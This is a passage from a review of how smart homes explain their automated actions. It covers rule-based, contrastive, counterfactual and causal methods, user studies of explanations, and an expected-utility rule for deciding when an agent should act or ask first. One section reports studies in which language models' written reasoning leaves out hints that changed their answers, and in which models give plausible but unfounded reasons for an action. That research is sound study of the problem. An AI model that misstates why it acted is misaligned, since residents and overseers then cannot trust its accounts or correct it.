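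The method assumes that a home has no duplicate or conflicting rules, which is unlikely to hold when several residents write them. If two rules fit, someone has to decide which one to report. *Conversation-Based Complex Event Management in Smart-Spaces* (2018) describes a chat assistant that named the earliest rule when several could have turned a light on, because that rule would have made the light come on in the first place. When one event had led to another, the assistant named the latest link in the chain. In the window and boiler example, it would name the cold room, not the window.

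SmartEx can explain the same action differently to different people. In its main example, Bob has written a rule that mutes the kitchen television during meetings in nearby rooms. Bob knows the rule, so he gets only the facts that triggered it. His colleague Alice gets both the facts and the rule. Dana, a visitor, learns only that Bob set a rule and that it has just run.

The software chooses among four versions of an explanation by considering, in order, what the person is doing, how often they have already had this explanation, their technical knowledge and their role. Each step removes unsuitable versions, and the software skips any step that would remove them all. Followed literally, this procedure can't give Dana the short version. She is asking for the first time, so the second step keeps only the two most detailed versions, and the last step, which considers her role as a guest, can't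 restore the short one. The paper's selection table is simplified, so the working software may behave differently. In a home, the check on what a guest may know should come first.

### What did the person expect instead?

People who ask why something happened often mean "why this instead of that?" A contrastive explanation answers by comparing what happened (the fact) with what the person expected (the foil). People rarely state the foil, so *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2024) extends SmartEx to guess it.

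Their software scores each rule that the person might have expected to run on four factors:

- how far its conditions overlap with those of the rule that did run
- whether this person wrote it
- how often it runs
- how often the system has explained it to this person before

It measures overlap as the number of conditions two rules share, divided by the number of distinct conditions across the two. For example, a fan rule requires a hot room with someone in it, and an air-conditioning rule requires both of those and a summer month. They share two of three conditions, so the score is 2/3.

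To combine the factors, the software uses TOPSIS, a standard method for ranking options on several criteria. TOPSIS puts the scores on a common scale and imagines an ideal option with the best score on every factor and a worst one with the poorest. It then measures each real option's distance from both:

closeness = distance from worst / (distance from worst + distance from ideal)

A score of 1 matches the ideal. In the researchers' first test, Alice wonders why the light outside a meeting room is orange when she has seen people leaving. The rule that turns the light green when the room is empty scores 0.83. A rule that turns the lights off in the evening scores 0.45, and one that turns them blue when rain is likely at lunchtime scores 0.36. The software therefore selects green as the color she expected and displays an explanation that the light is orange because the system detected people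 in the room. The researchers made up the figures for how often rules had run and how often the system had explained them, so the test shows that the method works as designed but doesn't show whether it can predict what real people expect.

Another of their tests shows a smaller weakness. The light stayed off because the door wasn't fully closed, but the explanation gave the cause as either movement in the room or the door's sensor. The software produced this "or" by negating the condition "no movement and door closed". It could have checked which of the two alternatives was true.

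This approach fits the laundry example badly. Herbold and colleagues define the foil as an action that the system should have performed, but the woman expected nothing to happen. Their software can represent her expectation only if the home has a rule whose action is to keep the machine off.

### What would have kept the machine off?

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have led to a different outcome. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) presents a method for generating one in a rule-based home. It covers the woman's case, in which a device changes state when the person expected it to stay as it was. The method still takes the foil, the outcome the person expected, from the contrastive software and does not check whether that guess is right.

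Suppose her home has two rules for the washing machine:

- **Priority 2:** if the machine is loaded and electricity is cheap, start it.
- **Priority 3:** if a hold is set, keep it off.

A hold is a setting that prevents the agent from controlling the machine. When both rules apply, the one with the higher priority number takes effect. *Generation of Counterfactual Explanations in Smart Environments* (Trapp, 2024), the thesis behind the paper, requires each rule to have a different priority so that two rules never tie.

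At 14:10 the machine was loaded, electricity was cheap and no hold was set. The machine started (the "fact") instead of staying off (the "foil"). The start rule is a "disturbing rule" because its conditions held and it prevented the foil. The hold rule is an "appropriate rule" because it could have produced the foil, but it was inactive.

The software now looks for changes that would have led to the foil. An additive change makes an appropriate rule run, and a subtractive change stops a disturbing rule by making one of its conditions false. If the machine had needed to move to a new state, the home might have required both kinds. It was already off, so either would do, which leaves three candidates:

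- A hold had been set (additive). The hold rule would have applied and outranked the start rule.
- The machine had not been loaded (subtractive).
- Electricity had been dear (subtractive).

In a larger home, this step can go several levels deep. If another rule sets a hold whenever a child is asleep, the software also looks for ways to trigger that rule, and picks whichever route needs fewer changes. If a rule keeps restoring a condition that the software needs to remove, it has to stop that rule too. It rejects any explanation that needs more than three changes.

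The next filter is controllability. Trapp and colleagues sort changes into those a person can make directly, those a person can make only through other rules, and those no one can control. The woman could have set a hold or emptied the drum, but neither she nor any rule in the house can change the price of electricity. The software therefore drops "if electricity had been expensive", even though it is true.

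The software ranks the remaining candidates on four properties. Sparsity is the number of changes required. Temporality is the time since the alternative state last occurred, which matters because people more readily imagine undoing recent events. Proximity is the number of other changes that would follow in the home. On abnormality, a candidate ranks higher if it removes something unusual or adds something usual. Suppose a hold was in force until 12:10, and the woman loaded the machine at 08:10. Over the past month, a hold has been set 40 per cent of the time and the drum has been loaded 70 per cent of the time. Cheap electricity lasts two hours a day. The table uses one simple method to turn these figures into scores.

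| Property | Hold set | Machine not loaded | Electricity dear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could she have done it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sparsity (lower is better) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temporality (lower is better) | 2 hours | 6 hours | 10 minutes |
| Proximity (lower is better) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Abnormality score (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

The hold matches the unloaded machine on two properties and beats it on the other two, so it ranks higher however the properties are weighted. The software then puts it into a sentence template to produce "The washing machine would have stayed off if a hold had been set."

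Without the filter, the low price of electricity would easily have been chosen as the explanation, because low prices are unusual and the price had dropped only ten minutes before the machine started. That explanation would have been correct, but it would have given the woman nothing she could act on.

The ranking depends on her history. If her last hold had ended ten days earlier instead of two hours earlier, TOPSIS with equal weights would give the hold a closeness of 0.17 and the unloaded machine 0.83. The explanation would then be that the machine would have stayed off if she hadn't loaded it, which she might take as an insult. If she had never set a hold, the system would have no time on record for it, and Trapp and colleagues assign such a change the maximum value to exclude it. Someone who doesn't know that the hold exists would therefore never learn about it from an explanation, although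 she needs to most. A designer could fix this by exempting controls that people have not used yet from this rule.

The method also uses the home's state at the time the person asks. At 18:30 the software would find no disturbing rule and no difference between the fact and the foil, so it has to use the stored state from 14:10 instead.

Even with the right data, the sentence about the hold leaves out cheap electricity. She can learn from it how to prevent the next wash but not why this one started, so she also needs the causal explanation. Trapp and colleagues showed both kinds of explanation to 17 people, whose preferences varied with the situation.

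### Causes that no rule mentions

Everything so far depends on a readable rule or a small model, but in the window and boiler example, no rule contains the link between the two. To find such links, Gallo and colleagues list which actions affect which conditions, such as temperature, light or air quality. Their software matches this list with the triggers of other rules and warns that airing the house may turn on the heating. It can also suggest a repair, such as opening the window only when the heating is off. This method identifies possible links, but does not establish whether opening the window actually caused the boiler to come on last Tuesday.

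One approach is to learn a causal model of the whole house. *To do or not to do* (2021) combined passive observation with experiments on the home, because observation alone can show that two things occur together but not which causes the other. In a simulated home, the method recovered a model close to the true one. In a real home, the experiments might mean switching the heating on and off while people are home.

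*CIRCE* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2024) searches for one cause of an event when a person asks about it, without building the whole model. It uses LIME, which varies the inputs around a particular case, observes how the output changes, and fits a simple model that applies only near that case. For the boiler, it might test what happens with the window closed or with a slightly higher outdoor temperature. CIRCE gave relevant answers in several simulated smart-home scenarios and scaled well with the number of variables.

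Someone also has to define what counts as the cause. An obvious test is whether the outcome would have been different without the event, but it fails when there is a backup. Suppose the woman's partner had set a timer to start the same wash at 14:30 if the machine hadn't run. The jumper would still have shrunk without the agent, so by this test the agent didn't cause the damage.

In a later paper, Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for actual causes*, use a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that deals with this. Roughly, a set of facts caused an outcome if three things are true:

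1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing those facts, while keeping some other facts as they really were, would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the set would pass the same test.

The timer never started the machine that afternoon. If the software keeps that fact fixed and removes the agent's command, the jumper is not ruined, so the command was a cause.

The search can be very large because the software can change each yes-or-no fact, keep it fixed or leave it free to follow from the others. With 20 facts, there are 3^20 combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Reyd and colleagues therefore keep only the most promising combinations at each stage, which is faster but may miss some causes. Their method doesn't need access to the rules, but it does need a way to work out what would have happened in each case, such as a simulation of the home. They also warn that many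 genuine causes make poor explanations. For example, the jumper wouldn't have shrunk without mains water, but that isn't a useful explanation for the woman.

Their algorithms handle values that change in separate steps, while temperature varies continuously. Two papers on computer-controlled machines extend the same idea. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) adapts it to systems that act over time, and *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) adapts it to inputs such as temperature or speed. The second paper tested its method on automated driving. Home systems make fewer urgent decisions than cars do, but simulators are available for few homes.

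### When a language model gives the reason

A language model can have two different jobs in an explanation. In the first, other software works out the cause and the model puts it into words. Herbold and colleagues use one to correct the grammar of their templates. In *Automatic generation of explanations in autonomous systems*, Peña-Cáceres, Mestre and colleagues give a specially trained model the type of explanation required, a profile of the user, current data from the home, past interactions and what the system changed. The model then writes, for example, that the irrigation came on because the soil was dry. The 118 people in their experiment liked the explanations. The model can still get the facts wrong, but anyone can compare its sentence with the data it received.

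In the second job, the model explains its own decision. Suppose a language model started the wash, and when the woman asks why, it replies that she usually does her laundry on Thursdays. The model produces this answer as it does any other text, by generating a likely continuation of the conversation, and a weekly habit is a very likely reason for doing laundry. It can do this without tracing the calculation that produced the command. If she asks in a new conversation, the model may have only the log to go on, and would be guessing about its earlier output much as she would.

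Some models write out their reasoning before they act. This is better evidence of why they acted than an explanation written afterwards, because the text can influence the command, but it can still leave out something that affected the decision. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

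In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, also from 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without hints. They asked pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and checked how often the models gave the same yes-or-no answer to both and justified each one. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13 per cent of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning turned on, in only 0.04 per cent.

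The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet look contradictory because the two tests measure different things. The second catches only reasoning that leads to contradictory answers, so a model can pass it while leaving out an important influence. The first begins with an influence that the researchers know was at work, which is closer to the woman's question, but its hints were artificial. Neither test involved a home, and companies have since replaced these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a late-2026 assistant would misstate its reasons. The results do show that a clear and sensible explanation is weak evidence of what drove a decision.

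The record of the command can settle part of the matter. The table checks some things that the model might tell the woman.

| The model's account | What the record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I started the machine at 14:10" | A command from the agent at 14:10 | True |
| "I used a gentle programme" | Cottons at 60°C | False |
| "Your partner asked me to" | No request from a person | False |
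| "Electricity was cheap" | Cheap rate until 16:00 | True, but it may not have mattered |
| "You usually wash on Thursdays" | Washes on six of the last eight Thursdays | True, but it may not have mattered |

The last two rows are difficult because the record can confirm that a reason is true but not that it affected the decision. To check, the supplier could rerun the model on the stored instructions and readings, leaving out one item at a time. Suppose the model starts the machine in 17 of 20 runs with everything included, in 16 of 20 without the history of Thursday washes, and in 4 of 20 without the price. Then the price had a large effect on the decision and the Thursday history had almost none, regardless of the explanation she was given. This is the same idea as varying the inputs in CIRCE, but with repeated runs to allow for chance.

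The test works only if the supplier still has the same version of the model, and removing one item at a time may miss the effect of two that work together. Testing five items also takes 100 runs on top of the original 20, all to explain a decision about one load of laundry. That may be reasonable after a flood or a break-in, but not each time the home switches a lamp on or off.

A simpler solution is to have the model propose a rule, such as "start the machine if it is loaded, electricity is cheap and no hold is set", and let ordinary software store the rule, check its conditions and send the command. SmartEx could then find the cause in the log, and the counterfactual method could give the woman an explanation that mentions the hold. She still couldn't be sure why the model proposed that rule, but she could read it and delete it before the next wash.

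## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

An accurate explanation may not help the person who reads it. Researchers have looked for three benefits: understanding, trust, and the ability to fix the problem. Suppose a smart home agent starts a loaded washing machine without being asked and shrinks a woman's jumper. If she understands why the wash ran, she can predict whether the agent will start a loaded machine next Thursday. If she trusts the agent, she is willing to leave it switched on and rely on it. To fix the problem, she has to find the right setting and change it before another jumper shrinks.

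Understanding and trust don't always increase together. If a user learns that her laundry agent starts whatever programme is on the dial, she understands it better and should trust it less. If the explanation is only that she usually washes on Thursdays, she may trust the agent more without knowing what to change. More trust is therefore good for her only if the agent deserves it, which a trust rating doesn't measure.

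### Why, Why Not, How To and What If

*Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) compared four of the question types that the Intelligibility Toolkit answers. More than 200 people saw examples of a system's behaviour, some with one type of automatically generated explanation and others with none. They then took a test of how well they understood the system.

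People who read "why" explanations understood the system better and trusted it more. "Why not" explanations led to a weaker understanding, though their readers still did adequately on the test.

The gap may come from how much of the rule each answer reveals. Suppose the laundry agent runs the machine only when the drum is full, electricity is cheap and the house is empty. When the machine runs, the Why answer lists all three conditions, which make up the whole rule. If it stays off, the Why Not answer lists only what was missing, perhaps the cheap electricity, and the reader still doesn't know about the drum or the house. She would need several Why Not answers, on different days, to learn the whole rule.

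This experiment gave people a test they could fail and compared them with a group that got no explanation. Many later studies did neither. But its participants were new to the system and saw one example after another, whereas the woman has only one example, a single wash.

In a companion study, *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2009), Lim and Dey asked which questions people want answered, since they may not care about everything an application could tell them. The researchers wrote scenarios around four real applications and ran two experiments. In the first, they recorded what questions people asked and in what circumstances. In the second, they asked people which types of information they would want, and checked whether supplying it made them more satisfied.

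Asking about circumstances was sensible, because the same person may want to know different things about different failures. Norval and Singh later found this in smart homes, where people were much more likely to ask about prevention when a door lock failed than when a window opened. A home that always explains why something happened first will sometimes not be telling people what they wanted to know.

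Lim's doctoral thesis, *Improving Understanding and Trust with Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications*, combines this work with a trial of an interactive prototype. Lim concludes that people are willing to use well-designed explanation features, and that these can improve both understanding and trust. However, Lim and Dey had also found a case in which explanations made people think worse of a system that was behaving well.

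### When the system shows its doubt

Lim and Dey suspected that explanations might do harm when an application's certainty was very low. In a large controlled study in 2011, they tested one application that responded to a person's location and another that responded to sound. They looked at how explanations affected people's understanding and impressions when the applications' certainty was higher or lower, and when the applications behaved appropriately or inappropriately.

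Explanations helped when the application was highly certain. They harmed people's impressions when it behaved appropriately but displayed low certainty.

Suppose the agent runs a wash on an afternoon when the woman is glad of it. Without an explanation, she is pleased. If the screen shows that the agent was only 55 per cent sure, she sees that its decision was little better than a coin toss and thinks less of the agent, even though the clothes are clean and intact.

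This doesn't obviously harm her. If the 55 per cent figure is sound, the agent will be wrong on about nine afternoons in twenty, and her lower opinion of it is more accurate than her earlier favourable one. The harm falls mainly on the supplier, which now has a commercial reason to show the agent's certainty when it is high and hide it when it is low. A supplier that did so would withhold the figure when a resident most needs a warning. She would lose out only if the number put her off an agent that was worth having, such as one that mostly switched lamps, where a wrong guess does little harm.

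People also have to know what the number refers to. Chiang and colleagues (2020) ran a user-enactment study, in which participants act out everyday situations with an imagined system. Participants interpreted a smart-home agent's confidence in its actions in various ways. These interpretations, and their ideas of how the agent worked, affected what they wanted it to tell them and how they would diagnose and improve it.

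The woman, for instance, could take the agent's 0.8 as the chance that her clothes will come out unharmed. An explanation that says only "80 per cent sure" makes that mistake easy. A longer version is much safer: "The agent estimated an 80 per cent chance that you wanted the wash. It did not check what was in the drum."

Chiang and colleagues also found that participants did not generally consider an action improper just because it was based on a false prediction. They accepted it if it seemed reasonable or potentially useful. An explanation might therefore make people more forgiving of an agent's mistake by showing that it had a sensible cause. It is uncertain how far this applies to someone with a real loss, like the woman who lost a jumper, because a person acting out a mistaken action loses nothing by it.

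### Lights that explain themselves

The early experiments were about context-aware applications in general. *The Effect of Explanation Design on User Perception of Smart Home Lighting* (2023) studied a product people have at home, the Philips Hue lighting system. The researchers interviewed ten people and then ran an online experiment with 452, using three everyday lighting scenarios and several explanation designs.

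Participants had a positive attitude towards explanations. Yet receiving one could reduce how much control they felt they had over the lights.

Explanations may lower residents' sense of control by drawing attention to automation they would otherwise ignore. If a lamp dims at ten o'clock, a resident may assume it is on a timer. When she reads a message saying that the system dimmed it after sensing how she was using the room, she learns that software is making decisions about her evening. She understands the system better but feels less in control, although her actual control hasn't changed. If this is right, the remedy would be to offer her some control along with the explanation, since hiding the explanation would restore only the feeling of control.

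The participants also preferred "system-based" explanations to "user-based" ones. In the laundry example, a system-based explanation would roughly be one about cheap electricity, and a user-based one would be about the woman's Thursday habit. This preference seems at odds with the two-year study by Jakobi and colleagues, which recommended relating a home's actions to residents' routines. Perhaps people want an explanation they can connect to their lives but dislike one that sounds as if the home has been watching them. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many ways.

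### Messages written by a language model

Peña-Cáceres and colleagues tested whether people liked explanations from their specially trained language model. In the test, 118 participants read five short scenarios, each with a generated message, and rated the messages on eight pairs of opposites, such as "confusing" and "clear", from −3 to +3. Of the ratings, 55.2 per cent were positive, 22.9 per cent neutral and 21.9 per cent negative.

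The average hides a large spread. The table gives the results for five of the eight pairs.

| Quality | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 66.4% | 17.6% | 15.9% |
| Clear | 62.2% | 17.8% | 19.9% |
| Reliable | 56.1% | 23.0% | 20.9% |
| Easy | 50.7% | 24.1% | 25.3% |
| Pleasant | 39.8% | 22.0% | 38.2% |

Participants found the messages useful but were almost evenly split on whether they were pleasant or annoying. The annoyance may have had little to do with the wording. In one scenario, the reader is in a video conference when the house's loudspeakers announce that the system has placed an order to restock the refrigerator. Some participants commented that explanations over a loudspeaker could be uncomfortable in real life.

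The messages varied in how much they explained. One explained in two sentences that the heating would not start because the living-room window was open, and asked the reader to close it. Another said that "the heating has turned off due to a configuration issue" and told the reader to adjust the settings by hand. It didn't identify the issue, so the reader could get warm that night but couldn't stop the fault from recurring. A third was a reminder to turn on the security system and didn't explain any action.

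These weaknesses arise because the software does no diagnosis and its suggestions come from general patterns that the model learned in training. Peña-Cáceres and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce generic instructions when the model lacks details about a device or its fault. They also kept to simple cases, without several rules acting at once.

No group read the scenarios without explanations, so the ratings can't show that an explanation was better than none. The participants were also an unusual group of householders. Of the 118, 94 were men, 49 were between 16 and 19 years old, and only about five rated their experience with technology as low.

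In a separate comparison, thirty professors, professionals and doctoral students rated explanations for ten scenarios on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing how the researchers had produced them. GPT-3.5's explanations scored 2.9 for usefulness when it received only a description of what the system had done, and 3.7 when it also received the user's profile, the state of the home and a specification of what the explanation should contain. The specially trained model's explanations, produced with the same structured information, scored 4.5.

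So the same model, GPT-3.5, wrote more useful explanations when it had more information. This should also hold for newer models, since even a far stronger one in a late-2026 home would need to know what happened on the afternoon in question. However, the raters judged whether an explanation was clear, useful and suited to the situation, and a made-up reason can be all three. The researchers warn that language models can produce plausible explanations that don't match the state of the system, and they had no way to catch such explanations.

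### Because it was cheap, or if a hold had been set?

Trapp and colleagues compared causal explanations with the counterfactual kind that their software generates. They recruited 17 people through personal contacts and interviewed each for 15 minutes. Each participant saw slides of six confusing scenes in a home or an office, with the room viewed from above. After each scene, the participant ranked three slips of paper, which offered a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation.

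Participants preferred neither type of explanation overall. They ranked the causal explanation first slightly more often than the other, but they also ranked it last more often. They generally liked "no explanation" least.

At the end, they rated the two types for language and for content:

| | Causal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the language | 4.24 | 2.94 |
| Usefulness of the content | 3.53 | 3.65 |

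The difference in content is only two points in total across all 17 people, too small to support a conclusion. The difference in language is 22 points and looks real, at least for these sentences. But a template produced the counterfactual sentences, and some were hard to read. In one, the blinds would have been "rolled down completely if the plant lights were not off", where "if the plant lights had been on" would have been clearer. The low score may therefore be due more to the template than to counterfactuals in general, and the researchers suggest using language models to improve the wording.

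The paired explanations also differed in content, which makes the comparison uneven. In one scene, the causal explanation for a silent speaker was that "no rule was executed", which is true but uninformative, while the counterfactual explanation mentioned that a meeting was going on. Participants who preferred the counterfactual there may have preferred it for that information rather than for its counterfactual form.

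People tended to choose causal explanations ("because") over counterfactual ones ("would have, if") under time pressure, possibly because causal explanations take less effort to read. Causal explanations did especially well in the first two scenes, but participants may still have been getting used to counterfactuals then. They chose counterfactuals more when they strongly wanted an explanation, when they wanted to change the situation, and when the explanation described something they could do.

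The last finding is the most useful for a home, but it is a little shaky. The paper gives the second scene as an example of a concise counterfactual that people could act on. But the sentence listed for that scene explains that a meeting-room door would be open if it were later than 8:30 in the morning, which nobody can act on. The researchers may have mixed up the scene numbers. If they also classified the scenes this way in the analysis, the link between usable advice and preference would be weaker than it looks.

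Still, the pattern fits the laundry example well. If the woman had been at home at 14:10 and heard water running into the machine, she would have wanted a short explanation at once, such as "Started because electricity is cheap." At 18:30 there is no hurry, and she wants to keep it from happening again, so the sentence about setting a hold is more useful. A designer can include both, with the cause first and the sentence about the hold on the next line.

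### Letting people act on the explanation

Someone who reads that a hold would have kept the machine off may still be unable to find the hold and set it. Trapp and colleagues asked participants what they preferred, and Peña-Cáceres and colleagues asked theirs how useful a message seemed, but neither group had to repair anything. Their responses are evidence that people expect to be able to use an explanation, and such expectations are often too optimistic. When Norval and Singh asked people to use a log to work out what had gone wrong, a third of them missed the security breach it recorded.

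*V-SHiNE* (Sadeghi, Scholz and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that could measure this better, a simulated home that runs in a web browser. A participant moves through the rooms in first person and operates devices, which the researchers' automation rules also operate. A researcher can set a task, such as turning off a heater, and arrange for it to fail.

The software can show an explanation automatically or on request, or let the participant type further questions. In one example, the heater will not turn off. The first explanation is that the room is below 15 degrees. A follow-up question can reveal the deeper cause, that the window is open and it is cold outside. Someone who gets only the first explanation will wait for the room to warm up instead of closing the window.

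V-SHiNE records what participants do, how long each task takes, and whether they give an explanation a thumbs up or down. A researcher could therefore see whether the people who liked an explanation also closed the window. The tool also accepts explanation software from other groups. Sadeghi and colleagues rebuilt an example from the CIRCE project, whose method for finding causes had until then been tested only in simulations without human participants.

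They have used the tool in a study with 159 people, which compared explanations that adapt to the context with explanations that stay the same. The 2026 paper gives no results from this study, and the full report was still under review when the paper came out. The study is therefore evidence that the tool can handle that many participants, but not yet that either kind of explanation helps.

Participants in a simulated home have a task and give it their full attention, whereas residents of real homes soon stop looking at such systems until something goes wrong. Sadeghi and colleagues leave homes with several users and long-term use to future work. These limits apply more strongly to the other experiments, whose participants mostly read or acted out scenarios. None of them had lived for months with the agent they were judging, and people's trust in a system can change a good deal after the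 first day as small mistakes accumulate.

### Does a wrong explanation also raise trust?

The smart-home experiments hardly address this. Trapp and colleagues reminded participants before each scene that the explanations were correct, so that doubts about accuracy wouldn't affect the rankings. That was reasonable for comparing two kinds of sentence, but it meant participants didn't have to judge whether an explanation was correct, as a resident must every time.

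A study from outside the home suggests, worryingly, that explanations can lead people to trust an unreliable system more. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment with such a system, whose task was hard for people to judge. Some participants saw only the system's prediction, and others also saw an explanation that could be misleading. Those who got the explanation rated their trust significantly higher and changed their own predictions to match the system's more often.

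How much this carries over depends on whether the resident can check the explanation. If the agent reports that it started the wash because nobody was home, but the woman was asleep upstairs, she will spot the mistake and trust the agent less. The wrong explanation is still useful because it exposes a faulty sensor. But if a language model gives her Thursday habit as its reason, she can't check whether the habit influenced the decision. This resembles the experiment, and a true but irrelevant fact may make the explanation more convincing.

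If a supplier chooses explanations by asking customers which ones they find clear and reliable, it could therefore end up with the most persuasive ones, whether or not they are correct. A better test would include some cases where the agent had acted for a bad reason, and count how many people noticed and changed the right setting.

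## When should the agent act, ask first or do nothing?

In the laundry example, the woman gets an explanation after the jumper has shrunk. A different choice at 14:10 would have helped her more. The agent had three options: start the machine, message her and wait for a reply, or leave the machine off.

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gave designers a method for choosing among these options. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can start a task. Horvitz illustrated the method with LookOut, an add-on for the Outlook email program. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something in response. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment.

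### The expected-utility rule

The rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. If p is the probability that the person wants the action, then:

value of acting = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

The value of doing nothing has the same form, with its own two outcomes. Acting becomes the better choice once p passes a threshold, which Horvitz calls p*. If a wanted action brings a benefit b and an unwanted one does harm h, both compared with doing nothing, the threshold is:

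p* = h / (h + b)

The agent should act at any probability above 0.5 when harm and benefit are equal, but only above 0.8 when the harm is four times the benefit. Unlike Bellotti and Edwards's three grades of control, this rule accounts for how much harm a mistake would do.

Asking first is usually the second-best of the three options. When the person wants the action, asking is a little worse than acting because it interrupts them, but when they don't want it, asking is much better than acting.

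For the laundry example, suppose, using invented numbers, that a wash the woman wants is worth 10 points to her and one she doesn't want is worth −40, because it may ruin clothes. A message is worth −2, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| Option | She wants the wash | She doesn't | Average value | Value at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −40 | 50p − 40 | 0 |
| Ask | 8 | −2 | 10p − 2 | 6 |
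| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.8, acting only breaks even. Over ten such afternoons, she would gain 80 points from eight good washes and lose 80 from two bad ones. If the agent asked every time and she always replied, she would get the same eight good washes, avoid the two bad ones and lose 20 points to the ten interruptions, for a net gain of 60.

The agent should do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.95, and act only when p is above 0.95. The agent in the example should therefore have asked.

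The benefit of the wash doesn't affect the choice between acting and asking, because a woman who answers her messages gets the washes she wants either way. Acting spares her the question but risks the harm, so it is better only when the expected harm, (1 − p) × h, is less than the inconvenience of being asked. Even if clean laundry were worth 100 points to her, the agent would need to be more than 95 per cent sure before starting the machine without asking.

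A lamp is different because an unwanted light does little harm. If a mistake is worth −3 and the other values stay the same, acting is worth 7.4 at p = 0.8 and asking is worth 6. The agent should switch the lamp on without asking whenever p is above 1/3. A household that sets one confidence threshold for every device will therefore get too many questions about lamps or too many unwanted washes.

### When nobody replies

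The calculated value of asking holds only if the woman sees the message and answers in time. If she replies with probability r, and the machine stays off when she doesn't, asking is worth 10pr − 2. At p = 0.8, this falls to 0 when she answers one message in four. If she answers less often than that, the agent should leave the machine off without asking.

Her absence makes asking less useful, but it doesn't make the wash safer or more welcome. Acting is still worth 0 at p = 0.8, whether or not her phone is switched off.

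At a higher probability, the best choice can depend on how often she replies. If p is 0.9, acting is worth 5 and asking is worth 7 when she always replies. If she replies only half the time, asking is worth 2.5, so acting becomes the better option even though its value hasn't changed. In practice, acting may be worth less when nobody is home, since somebody there could hear the water and stop the machine before it heated up.

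Horvitz's LookOut system treated silence as a refusal. It asked its question, waited for a time that depended on how likely the person was to want help, and withdrew with an apologetic gesture if there was no answer. Treating silence as a refusal is a sensible default for a washing machine too.

Better timing may avoid the problem. LookOut delayed its offers because people wanted time to read an email before accepting help with it, and they wanted more time for longer messages. The laundry agent, by contrast, needed to ask earlier. By 14:10 the woman had been out for over an hour. If the agent had asked while she was putting on her coat, she would probably have replied, and could have looked in the drum.

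When the agent is unsure, it could also take a smaller action. When LookOut could not work out the time of a meeting, it showed the relevant week of the calendar instead of guessing. Similarly, a heating agent that is unsure when someone will be home could warm the house to 17 degrees instead of 21. A washing machine has fewer intermediate options, but the agent could prepare a start command for the resident to confirm with one tap.

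### Where the numbers come from

Horvitz trained LookOut's first model on about 1,000 emails, half of which needed a calendar. The software then kept learning from its user. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as an example of one that needed scheduling.

An even split is convenient for training, but real cases are rarely split evenly. Suppose the laundry agent learned from equal numbers of afternoons when the woman did and didn't want a wash, although she wants one on only one afternoon in three. Without a correction, the agent would estimate 0.8 when the true probability was about 0.67. Acting would then be worth −6.7 instead of 0, while asking would still have a positive value of 4.7.

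Asking also limits the damage from errors in p. If the agent's estimate of p is 0.1 too high, it overestimates the value of acting by five points but the value of asking by only one.

Learning becomes harder once the agent starts acting. If it runs the machine at 14:10, it can no longer observe whether the woman would have started a wash herself that evening. It might treat her silence as approval, although she may not have noticed. Occasional questions are therefore useful beyond that afternoon's decision, because her answers show whether the agent's estimates are accurate.

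The values of the outcomes are harder to learn than p because a household may seldom suffer a really bad one. LookOut had default values that users could change, and it also let them set the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold is easier than putting a value on a jumper, but it implies one. If a question takes off 2 points and the woman lets the agent act without asking when p is above 0.9, she is in effect valuing an unwanted wash at −20, which halves the harm, perhaps without her meaning to.

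The decision to ask doesn't depend on an exact penalty for an unwanted wash. At p = 0.8, asking remains better than acting as long as that penalty is more than 10 points. The penalty for asking also matters, and it depends on what the person is doing. A message with a penalty of 2 points on a quiet afternoon may have a much higher one during a job interview.

The laundry calculation's biggest weakness is leaving out a third possibility, that the woman wanted the wash but without the jumper in it. A question could remind her about the jumper, especially if it mentioned that the dial was at 60 degrees. Asking may therefore be worth more than the formula implies.

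Horvitz describes a working system and a small study of timing, but no experiment testing whether people were better off with these thresholds than with simpler ones. The mathematics shows which option is best for a given set of values, but not whether the designer has chosen the right values.

### How people respond to an agent's confidence

If an agent shows people its estimate of p, they may not treat it as a probability. For *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants* (2020), Chiang, Chou and colleagues invited 20 people aged 20 to 33 to a laboratory in Taiwan furnished as a living room. Each participant acted out 12 scenes, such as waking up and wanting the light on, while a researcher secretly operated the appliances. Some actions were wrong or late. Messages gave the system's confidence as "20%", "80%", "low" or "high".

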